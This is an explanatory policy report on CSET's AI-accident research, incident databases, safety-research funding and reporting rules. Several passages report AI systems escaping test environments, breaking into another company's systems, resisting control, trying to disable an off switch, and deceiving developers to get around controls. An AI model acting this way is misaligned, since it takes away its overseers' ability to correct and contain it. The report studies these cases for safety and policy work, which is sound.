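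This reasoning is better than it looks. If Routr had made 100 strange choices and all had worked out, a standard rule of thumb would put the chance of the next one being bad at 1 in 102, or about 1 percent. But all 100 choices came from November and December, so the dispatchers' experience was good evidence only about days like those, and the turn of the year seems to have disrupted the software.

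So the accident probably began as a robustness failure, but Arnold and Toner class it under assurance because people could have stopped it and didn't. The dispatchers showed *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants. A warning that the day's inputs looked unlike the training data might have given them a reason to step in.

### Five conditions that make accidents likelier

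Arnold and Toner drew five risk factors from past accidents, many of which did not involve AI. The first is competitive pressure, which leads organizations to release faulty systems or cut back on testing and training. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which did not use machine learning. Boeing rushed to develop it to compete with an Airbus model, and two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people.

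They next discuss system complexity, drawing on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argues that some accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands. An AI error in such a system can spread from one component to the next, and engineers may struggle to trace it. A system like Global Eye can also act so fast that it does damage before an operator knows anything is wrong.

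Users are another source of risk. A simple question-and-answer screen makes it look as if users need no training, so they may trust the system too much and miss its mistakes. Training doesn't fully solve this, because even skilled operators stop paying attention when nothing happens for a long time.

Finally, many copies of one model can fail together. If 10,000 taxis each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of crashing on any given day, and the causes are independent, there will be about one crash a day. If all the risk comes from a shared flaw that is triggered on one day in 10,000, the average is the same, but all 10,000 taxis crash on the same day. In the brief's example, a software update makes a fleet of taxis brake whenever they detect a face near the windshield. When buses start carrying ads with a picture of Bruce Springsteen, the taxis brake and cause thousands of collisions.

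The list is sensible, but all five factors concern the setting in which people use a system. A highly capable agent with its own goal would look no more dangerous on this list than a simple classifier with the same users, speed and number of copies.

The list also omits the way governments buy software. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that accidents are more likely when operators first give feedback at the final testing stage, too late to change the basic design. Operators then get confusing controls and discover hidden faults in the field. In one of the study's examples, a Patriot missile battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud in 1991 because its clock drifted the longer it ran, and the crew had kept it running for days. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The study says explanations like Perrow's often overlook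 such causes. None of Arnold and Toner's recommendations deals with procurement either, though the government controls its own purchases more directly than it controls private companies.

### How much an invented accident can prove

Arnold and Toner present their scenarios as hypothetical but realistic. Scenarios made sense because the accidents on record in 2021 were mostly wrongful arrests, biased hospital software, harmful recommendations and crashes of individual cars. An agency that waited for statistics on larger disasters would have acted only after those disasters happened. Scenarios can also show how a technical fault can combine with an overconfident operator or a nervous rival, which a table of error rates can't do.

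But a story is poor evidence of probability. The writer chooses to make every safeguard fail, and each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. If each of four steps in the missile story had a 10 percent chance of following from the one before, only one strange glare in 10,000 would end in a Chinese strike. How worrying that is depends on how often such glares occur and how bad the strike would be, and the brief doesn't estimate either.

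The twelve stories also differ in how closely they follow real events. In one, navigation apps send drivers into a wildfire because the evacuated roads are empty, much as California drivers reported in 2017. The early steps of the missile story also have real support. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* examines the Patriot's failures in the 2003 Iraq war, when batteries mistook two allied aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three crew members. The chip-factory story has the least support from real events. Together the stories give good reason to look into AI accidents, but much weaker grounds for ranking some dangers above others.

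### A sentence about resisting control

Arnold and Toner mention only once in the brief, near the end of their discussion of assurance, that an AI system "might even actively resist being controlled," either by design or through a strategy it learned in training.

The story that follows illustrates only resistance by design. Faulty wiring misleads an airliner's autopilot on the way into Dallas, and the plane banks hard. The pilots pull back on the control wheel, but a stabilization feature softens sudden movements of the wheel, as its designers intended, and the plane crashes into a hotel. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes inspired this story too. None of the twelve stories involves a system that learned to resist. Optimizr comes closest because it finds a destructive plan that nobody asked for, but nobody tries to stop it. The subject doesn't come up again in the risk factors or recommendations.

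Arnold and Toner covered only technology that existed or soon would, which in 2021 was a fair reason to treat the subject briefly. It has since become much less speculative. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in summer 2026. According to *Sovereign Agents*, a report by Ben Hayum for CNAS, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests that summer. Escaping a test environment is still different from defying an order to stop.

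### Was safety research badly underfunded?

Arnold and Toner recommended sharing information about accidents and near misses, investing in safety research, building up standards and testing, and cooperating across borders. They thought market pressure alone would do too little. They argued for more safety research funding by claiming that government and industry spent billions a year on AI research and "almost none" of it on safety.

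Their source for this is weak. They cite *The Future of AI and Cybersecurity*, a 2019 article by their CSET colleague Ben Buchanan, who reports an estimate by Jason Matheny, then CSET's director. Matheny put the share at around 1 percent, but he was estimating it for security, meaning the protection of AI systems from hackers. Security overlaps with robustness but leaves out most of specification and assurance.

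CSET produced better evidence seven months later. Toner and Acharya used the center's Map of Science, which groups research papers into clusters based on citations between them. They searched for terms such as "adversarial example" and "corrigibility" (a system's openness to correction) and found 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained one of the terms and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. They then sampled titles and abstracts and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40 percent of the papers seemed relevant.

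Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers: 6,154 in robustness, 5,004 in interpretability and 4,039 in reward learning, which covers ways for a system to learn its objective from people. Clusters made up mostly of AI papers held more than 1.9 million papers, so the safety clusters' share was about 0.8 percent.

The count could be too high or too low. Toner and Acharya's own estimates of relevance imply that only about 12,500 of the papers were really about safety. But many safety papers must be in clusters on other subjects, and the search left out "distributional shift" because the term is so common in machine learning. The count also excluded a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risks and futures, which would have included much of the writing on loss of control. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was among the most cited works in that cluster. Toner and Acharya put the cluster in an appendix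 because most of it was not technical research on the three chosen topics.

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has since used a trained classifier to make larger counts of AI safety research. ETO's *How we define AI safety* deliberately defines this research broadly, as work that helps AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects. The definition covers bias and user training as well as alignment. *The state of global AI safety research* gave the first results in 2024, and *Still a drop in the bucket* extended them by a year.

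A rough update using the observatory's latest data puts safety at close to 3 percent of AI research. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024, 21 percent of the world's total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10 percent of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in all.

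*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) takes a narrower approach, counting work on advanced AI and misalignment and putting fairness and general reliability in separate categories. It uses a language model to analyze the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences.

| Count | What it covers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Three technical areas, to 2021 | 15,197 | 0.8% |
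| ETO | Broad definition, 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% |
| ETO | Broad definition, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 2% |
| ETO | Broad definition, 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Two of the conferences, 2026 | 999 | 8.3% |

All of these counts support the view that safety was a very small part of AI research in 2021. Its share has since grown a great deal at the leading conferences, so the 1 percent figure no longer holds there, but the growth has been uneven. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, 34 were about scheming and deception and only 9 were about control, the study of how to prevent an untrustworthy system from causing harm. Researchers publish much of that work elsewhere, so the totals are higher.

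Companies have too little reason to pay for this research themselves, which is a better argument for public funding than a count of papers. Counting papers can't settle whether the field lacks money, because papers differ in cost, companies keep some research private, and nobody has established what the right share would be. The US government now makes the argument about companies' incentives when describing its own needs. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research plan from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes the special problems of AI in national security as "underfunded and under-explored" because they bring no immediate commercial payoff.

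### What became of the proposals

The brief's call for shared accident reports grew into a separate line of work at CSET. The federal government did fund safety research, in modest amounts. The National Science Foundation announced that it awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects on safe learning systems in 2023. One project, at Virginia Tech and Berkeley, dealt with power systems under distributional shift, a problem close to the brief's story of a blackout caused by false data. Part of the program's support came from a private funder, Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $5 million grant. NSF has since archived the funding opportunity.

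These sums are small compared with general AI spending. NSF's core AI budget for 2025 was $494 million, according to *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026) by Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants. Scientific American reported that the White House pledged $5 billion in January 2026 for the use of AI in science.

AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026, is more ambitious. It sets 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and robustness, and offers university teams access to the most advanced models. Granted AI expects grants of about $750,000 to $3 million each. The plan addresses the possibility that Arnold and Toner mentioned and dropped. DARPA wants secure enclosures designed on the assumption that the agent inside may be untrustworthy, because its learned goals may differ from its operator's, and ways to correct or pause an agent while it is running. By 2026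 the Pentagon was treating control of a wayward agent as an engineering problem for national security, which suggests that a national security approach could have included the subject all along.

On standards, the brief recommended that Congress fund a National AI Testbed, a digital platform at NIST with shared data, code and test environments where anyone could stress-test a system. No platform seems to have opened under that name. In January 2023 NIST published the AI risk framework that Congress had ordered, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now evaluates leading models. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at $55 million, but its own breakdown allots only $10 million of that to the center's operations. CAISI also began work on standards for AI agents in February 2026, according to Granted AI. The government has therefore gained some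 capacity to test the most capable models, but the brief proposed a broader service that a utility or a hospital could also have used.

Allies have gone ahead with cooperation, partly without the US government. The Alignment Project, run by UK AISI, has awarded its first 60 grants and raised £27 million for research. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and several American companies, including OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. UK AISI does not list the US government as a partner.

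Arnold and Toner also suggested accident prevention as a topic for talks with China, which faces the same risks. China has become a more substantial partner for such work, as its output of English-language safety papers grew 365 percent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66 percent for the United States, according to ETO. American policy has leaned toward competition instead, and DARPA presents AI Forge as supporting "American AI dominance."

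In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the missile story, this agreement would not have stopped Global Eye from launching interceptors, but it would have required a person to make that decision on the Chinese side. Like Petrov, that person might have had a few minutes to doubt the radar.

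## How did CSET classify real harms from AI, and what did the data show?

CSET began classifying real AI accidents in 2021, using reports from the AI Incident Database. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains this public collection, which opened in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors group reports about the same event into one "incident". They accept any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

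CSET's first classification scheme covered 100 incidents and reused the categories from its explainers. Coders could name more than one cause per incident. The totals on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page show that they blamed specification in 45 incidents, robustness in 35 and assurance in 16. These real incidents looked different from Arnold and Toner's twelve stories, which had twice as many robustness failures as specification failures. But the coders defined specification broadly enough to cover almost any unwanted behavior.

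Most of the harm was slight. Coders rated 46 incidents as negligible and 6 as severe. Eight incidents involved a death. In 44 cases, the coders couldn't tell whether the incident had caused harm or was a near miss, and CSET designed the second edition of its scheme mainly to address that problem.

### What counts as an AI harm

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the CSET AI Harm Framework. Under the framework, an AI harm requires four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behavior. The entity may be a person, a company, a place or a thing. The link is direct if the harm would not have occurred without the system's behavior, even if other causes contributed.

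Two of CSET's examples do not qualify as AI harm. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had forgotten to set the brakes after maintenance, so the train's AI had no part in the crash. In the other example, a formula for estimating kidney function underestimated the risk to Black patients for decades. The formula was directly linked to the harm, but CSET's definition of AI for this project excluded rule-based and statistical methods. The framework lets each user choose a definition of AI, so another group could count the formula as AI.

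Hoffmann and Frase also separate *tangible* harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from *intangible* harm, which generally can't be observed directly. Injury, financial loss and property damage are tangible, while discrimination, rights violations and the spread of harmful content are intangible. One incident can involve both. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model and wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, which pushed many into debt. The model also discriminated against immigrants by treating a second nationality as a sign of risk.

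The distinction between tangible and intangible harm is useful mainly because people agree more about tangible harm. CSET's annotators were most consistent about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. One hard case was an automatic camera at a Scottish soccer match that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment for the fans and others emotional harm to the referee.

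The framework also separates harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred. Suppose a self-driving car fails to see a red light. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a *harm event*. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a *near miss*, because only luck or an unusual intervention prevented harm. If the road is empty, it is a *harm issue*, because the same fault could injure someone later. Near misses are a subset of harm issues. If the Soviet warning system had used AI, Petrov's decision would have made the 1983 false alarm a near miss.

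CSET did not separate intangible harms that occurred from those that only might have, because news reports rarely contain enough detail to tell which was the case.

### One death, step by step

*Incident 4* in the AI Incident Database concerns an Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. CSET's coders classified incidents by answering the questions listed on the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page.

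The coders first consider whether the setting made harm a realistic possibility. It did, because a car can hit physical objects and Uber was testing this one on a public road. They then ask whether tangible harm occurred, without yet considering the role of AI. The answer is yes, because a person died.

Hoffmann and Frase next ask whether the incident involved an AI system and whether its behavior led to the harm. They answer yes to both, because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognized Herzberg too late. Finally, tangible harm requires a specific victim who is identifiable in principle. Herzberg's name is known, so her death is a tangible harm event.

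A second set of questions covers the intangible harms that CSET tracked: harmful content, discrimination, and violations of rights or democratic norms. The victim of these harms can be a group with a shared characteristic. The basic facts of the crash suggest none of them. The coders also record how much autonomy the system had, using three levels. A car that drives itself while a person watches and can take over is at the middle level.

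This procedure establishes that AI was involved in a death, but it leaves the technical cause open. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported from federal investigators' documents that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers. If so, the fault lay partly in what the designers had asked the car to do, which is closer to a failure of specification than of robustness. The first edition had a field for recording that judgment. The second made harm easier to identify but removed the field, and with it the connection to CSET's own account of why AI systems fail.

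### Two years of coding by hand

Between June 2022 and June 2024, CSET applied the new taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents. Two annotators classified each one independently, colleagues reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection again before publication. Paeth and colleagues explain that definitions and worked examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it, partly because they had different cultural and personal experiences.

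The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page compares all the annotated incidents with those that met CSET's definition of AI harm. Some of the sectors were:

| Sector | All annotated incidents | Met CSET's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
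| Education | 15 | 6 |
| Defense | 2 | 1 |

Across all sectors, 174 of the 268 entries in a public database of AI incidents, or about 65 percent, met CSET's stricter definition of AI harm. (An incident could fall into more than one sector.) Among the incidents that met the definition, race was the most common basis for discrimination, with 37 incidents, followed by sex with 18.

The number of defense incidents matters because CSET studies national security. There were only two, too few to learn much from about military AI. The low count is also poor evidence that military AI is safe, because the database depends on public reports and armed forces have reasons to keep their failures secret.

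CSET has stopped annotating incidents. The database grew from about 540 incidents in June 2023 to more than 1,200 by October 2025, so classifying all of them by hand would have taken far more labor.

### Six ways in which AI causes harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann traced the "chain of harm", the events leading from a system's deployment to the damage, in more than 200 of the annotated incidents and found six recurring mechanisms. Because CSET had not chosen those incidents at random, Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 from the larger database.

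One of the three intentional mechanisms is *harm by design*, which both the developer and the user intend. It includes harm from weapons, but the database also has dozens of cases involving sexual deepfakes, many of them made with "nudify" apps that produce fake nude images of people without their consent. Hoffmann suggests banning uses that society finds unacceptable and, for armed forces and police, recommends clear rules, named responsibilities and independent bodies that can audit decisions.

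*Misuse* requires only a user with bad intentions. TikTok's software sometimes removed posts automatically once enough users had reported them, so trolls mass-reported posts by minority creators to silence them. Developers can restrict what their generative models produce, but a safeguard that blocks phishing emails will probably block some ordinary emails too.

In *attacks on AI systems*, a hostile outsider exploits a weakness. Most of the recorded attacks were experiments, such as one showing that flaws in Tesla's Autopilot could send a car into oncoming traffic. Attacks outside the laboratory are mostly prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Hoffmann advises developers to assume that some part of a system will be compromised and to avoid basing important decisions on a single input.

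The first unintentional mechanism is *AI failures*, which include errors, malfunctions and bias. For example, Arkansas's home-care program miscalculated the hours of more than 19 percent of its beneficiaries. Neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann therefore wants agencies and companies to offer human review of automated decisions, so that people don't have to go to court.

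A *failure of human oversight* occurs when the people supposed to catch an error let it through. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for impostors in an English test that immigrants to Britain took. The software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. If 10 test-takers in 100 had cheated and the software had caught them all, 87 of the 97 people it flagged would have been honest. Yet the human reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government canceled thousands of visas. Hoffmann suspects that the reviewers were swayed by automation bias and by a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Explanations of a system's output can make such biases worse, so Hoffmann calls for more experiments on how people and machines work together.

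*Integration harm* occurs when a working system is used in the wrong setting. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, double the earlier number, and officers arrived later at 911 calls and were less likely to make an arrest. Assessing the likely effects with the people affected before deployment might have revealed the problem.

### How far the findings go

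AI failures were the most common mechanism of harm, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents in the random sample and probably between 38 and 51 percent of the whole database at the time. In 48 other cases, Hoffmann could not tell whether the harm was by design or from misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model produced a deepfake or whether the model's developer intended that use. The distinction matters in practice because a ban on harmful apps targets developers, while safeguards on general models target users.

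Hoffmann concludes that no single approach will prevent AI harm, and the cases support this well. Better cybersecurity, for example, would not have helped the immigrants who lost their visas. Hoffmann also recommends mandatory incident reporting, because news stories leave out much about the systems involved.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with a model's capabilities. The cases show that simple systems can do serious damage, which is a good reason not to regulate only the most powerful models. But Hoffmann did not measure capability across the sample or calculate a correlation. Simple systems had also been in use longer and in many more places, so they had more chances to cause recorded harm. A comparison of risk would need to count harms per use and weigh their severity. Hoffmann also explicitly limits the conclusion to the past, and by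 2026 companies were selling agents that could do far more without supervision than most of the systems in Hoffmann's examples.

### Severity scores from a language model

Hoffmann and Frase had planned to add severity to the framework. Another group did this with a tool, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), that sends each incident to a language model twice. The model first summarizes the reports and sorts the harms into ten categories based on CSET's. It then rates severity in each category using only the structured facts, because commentary in the original articles had led to mistakes.

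This tool became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which now covers 1,600 incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page on harm, the tracker has since added categories for psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's understanding of the world) and child sexual exploitation. Each category has five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

How accurate are the scores? Early spot checks by Mylius suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more careful pilot, in which two experts and eight models rated the same ten incidents. It measured agreement on severity with a statistic called weighted kappa:

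κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two experts scored 0.31 against each other, so their disagreement was 69 percent of what chance would have produced. Several models scored 0.31 or higher when the researchers compared them with the experts' agreed answers.

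This standard is easy to meet because the experts settled on those answers after discussing their differences, which should remove some individual errors. A third expert no better than the first two could therefore agree more closely with the settled answers than the two had agreed with each other. The sample was also tiny, and Haiku 4.5, which was among the best models on severity, had the lowest average consistency, giving the same answer on repeated runs only 69 percent of the time across all the classification tasks. The MIT group plans a larger study and advises readers to treat the tracker's patterns as indicative.

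Narrower questions may be easier. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tested a model on self-driving car injuries and chatbot incidents. Average agreement between the model and people was 0.69 for the car injuries and 0.81 for the chatbot incidents, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between the people themselves. The test had too few raters to show that the model was as reliable as a person.

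Other researchers already use the tracker's scores. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzes 44,940 of them, covering 1,498 incidents, and treats them only as rankings. That is sensible because a score of 4 is worse than a score of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Any errors in the original ratings still carry over into the results.

The tracker's figures on intent also seem to differ from Hoffmann's. Hoffmann found that most incidents were unintentional, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative classes 51 percent as intentional. This may be partly because Hoffmann assumed that harm was unintentional in borderline cases. The incidents in the database have also changed. Tools for generating video, voices and images now account for around half of those reported, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the share involving fraud and scams rose every year from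 2021 to 2025.

### What incident data can't measure

Incident data are good evidence that a kind of harm is possible, and they can show how it came about, but not how common it is. Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms in one year and journalists report one in ten, so the database gains 100 incidents. The next year AI causes 800 harms, but journalists have become more interested and report one in four, so the database gains 200. Recorded incidents have doubled even though harms fell by a fifth.

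Coverage is uneven in other ways too. In early 2023, more than 99 percent of the reports in the database were in English. Dramatic stories are also more likely to be included than quiet ones. According to slides published by NIST, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported.

Incidents would be hard to count even if the list were complete. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused of fraud. The database counts this scandal as one incident, the same as the camera that followed the referee's head. Severity scores help with this, but it is still hard to decide where one incident ends and another begins.

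Researchers also differ on which events to count. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines three databases into 1,901 incidents and keeps only harm that occurred. It excludes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, while CSET's framework includes many of them as harm issues. Counting only actual harm suits a study of damage, but CSET's approach is more useful for prevention because a near miss can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

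Some harms don't occur as separate events. Hoffmann's examples are AI's energy use and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. A gradual handover of decisions to machines, the passive form of loss of control, would also be easy to miss, because each decision might look reasonable by itself and there would be no single event for journalists to report.

### Would a loss of control show up?

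An active loss of control could meet CSET's definition of AI harm if it did damage. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the incident had an identifiable victim and a direct link to an AI system's behavior. But CSET's second-edition taxonomy has no field for resisting or escaping human control. Its autonomy levels describe how much supervision people had arranged, so an agent that evaded its supervisors could receive the same code as an unsupervised shopping recommender. The first edition came closer to covering loss of control, because its assurance category included systems that people "could not adequately" monitor or control.

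Hoffmann's six mechanisms have a similar gap. The July break-in would probably count as an AI failure, like the miscalculated care hours in Arkansas. But Hoffmann's remedy for such failures is a review process for people who receive a wrong decision, which would do nothing about an agent that had left its test environment.

The MIT tracker is better equipped because it records whether a human or an AI caused the harm and whether the cause was intentional, and its list of risks includes misalignment. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the overwhelming majority of incidents under AI safety and failures come from a lack of capability or robustness. Those figures mostly describe systems already in use, since only 2 percent of all the incidents happened before deployment. Much of the evidence about loss of control comes from tests before deployment, so the database mostly leaves out the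 setting where warning signs are most likely to appear first.

A record with no loss-of-control incidents would also be weak reassurance. If none of 1,600 incidents involved a loss of control, a standard rule of thumb would put the true share below about 3 in 1,600, or 0.2 percent. That limit would apply only to future incidents that resembled the recorded ones, and more capable agents could cause different kinds. It also wouldn't account for severity, and a single loss of control could do more damage than all the other incidents together.

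The idea of a near miss could still be useful here. CSET already counts a car that runs a red light on an empty road as a harm issue, even though it harms nobody. Coders could treat an agent that tried and failed to disable its off switch in a test the same way. They would need reports from the developers who run the tests, since journalists usually learn of such attempts only when a developer chooses to disclose them.

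## What incident-reporting rules did CSET propose, and how do they compare with those adopted?

CSET proposed that governments require incident reports, because incident data drawn from news coverage has gaps. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) set out who should report and to whom, and *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) specified what a report should contain. Ren Bin Lee Dixon is an AI policy analyst. Heather Frase led CSET's work on AI assessment when the first brief came out and sat on the board of the nonprofit that runs the AI Incident Database.

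### Three channels into one system

Dixon and Frase call their system a hybrid because it combines three kinds of reporting. Under *mandatory reporting*, organizations that develop or operate AI must report certain incidents and may face legal consequences if they don't. *Voluntary reporting* lets them report incidents that the mandatory rules don't cover. *Citizen reporting* is open to everyone else, including journalists, watchdog groups and people an AI system has harmed.

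All reports would go to an independent body, such as a government agency. Dixon and Frase thought existing American guidelines were weak on this point because they let incident data go back to the companies involved. One authority would also set minimum reporting requirements for every sector. A hospital regulator could add its own questions, but its core data would match a transport regulator's, so researchers could combine the two.

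### What other industries taught them

The evidence for mandatory reporting comes largely from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 harmful events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system run by a hospital accreditor collected 176 from the state over a similar period. That ratio of about 63 to 1 probably exaggerates the effect of making reporting mandatory, because the voluntary system asked only for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and New York's may have covered a broader range.

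Dixon and Frase also credit New York's data with making hospitals safer. The state used the data to write new procedures in 2001, and operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. These numbers are too small to show much, because chance would produce a drop at least that large about one time in seven even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

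Hospital reporting also shows the problem with having no common standard. More than half of US states based their hospital reporting rules on the same national list of serious events, but many changed the list, so nobody can simply add up the states' counts.

Dixon and Frase took the idea of an independent investigator from transport. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the root causes of major accidents and recommends changes, which it can't enforce but a separate agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can. In 2021 the latter ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. It recorded 522 in less than two years, after investigating only 42 in the previous five. Dixon and Frase reasonably attribute the jump partly to the order, but reporting a crash also takes much less work than investigating one, and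 more of these cars were on the road.

They also suggest an AI version of the flight recorder, which would save a snapshot of a model's technical state and surroundings during an incident.

Neither CSET brief proposes a deadline for reporting AI incidents. Dixon and Frase say only that reports should be prompt. Cybersecurity rules offered examples of deadlines. Federal agencies had one hour to report an incident, and banks had 36 hours. In 2022 Congress ordered a rule that would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Before these mandates, many organizations weren't sure what they could legally share.

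### Near misses and the reporting form

The 2025 brief adapts its definitions from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. In a *near miss*, luck or intervention prevents such harm. A *hazard* is an unsafe condition that hasn't yet led to an event. Dixon and Frase would make reporting mandatory for incidents and near misses but voluntary for hazards.

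Counting near misses is especially useful when disasters are rare. Suppose AI agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a year. Automatic monitoring stops 900, human reviewers stop 99 of the remaining 100, and one does serious damage. If the monitoring gets worse and stops only 800, reviewers face 200 dangerous actions and about two get through. The rise from one disaster to two could easily be luck, but an agency that also counts the actions reviewers stopped would see an increase from 99 to about 198 and know that something had changed. This works only if near misses have the same causes as disasters and people notice them.

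Near misses are hard to distinguish from hazards, even for CSET. In the 2025 brief, a self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty intersection is a near miss, but under CSET's 2023 framework a similar case would have been a harm issue. Under a mandatory system, the classification determines whether the company has to file a report.

The form itself has nine parts:

- the type of event
- the type of harm, using seven OECD categories in place of CSET's tangible and intangible harms
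- the technical and human causes
- severity, including duration, the number of people affected and whether they could opt out
- technical documents about the model and its training data
- the context, including dates, location and existing safeguards
- the organizations and people involved
- the response
- an assessment of the ethical impact

Dixon and Frase included existing safeguards because transport and health agencies record them more carefully than AI databases do. Apart from critical infrastructure, the form covers little related to national security, which is surprising for a security think tank. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) instead starts from threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

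### What governments adopted

When CSET surveyed incident-reporting rules in 2024, China already had them in force, and the European Union, Brazil and Canada were considering them. The EU and California have since adopted reporting requirements for developers of the most capable models.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, compares these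 deadlines with those in American state laws. The Commission began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and has a much higher threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

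- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control that leads to death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it

| | CSET's proposal | EU duty for general-purpose models | California SB 53 |
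|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system, with limits to be set later | Models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office designates | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Harm required | Any harm in the OECD definition | Serious harm to people, rights, infrastructure, security, property or the environment | Catastrophe, death or injury, except for some deception |
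| Near misses | Mandatory | Outside the basic duty | Only some deception |
| Deadline | "Promptly" | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | Independent body | AI Office and national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |

California has adopted part of CSET's hybrid proposal. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. Large developers must send the office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models. But the incident report leaves out most of what CSET wanted. It covers only the date, the nature of the incident and whether a frontier model was involved, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

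New York's RAISE Act sets a general deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. No general federal law requires AI developers to report incidents, though older rules for particular sectors, such as cars, can cover some accidents. A June 2026 executive order created only a voluntary program for giving the government early access to models. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group ARI, describes growing interest in Congress, including the Secure AI Act of 2024, which did not become law.

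### Two incidents on CSET's form

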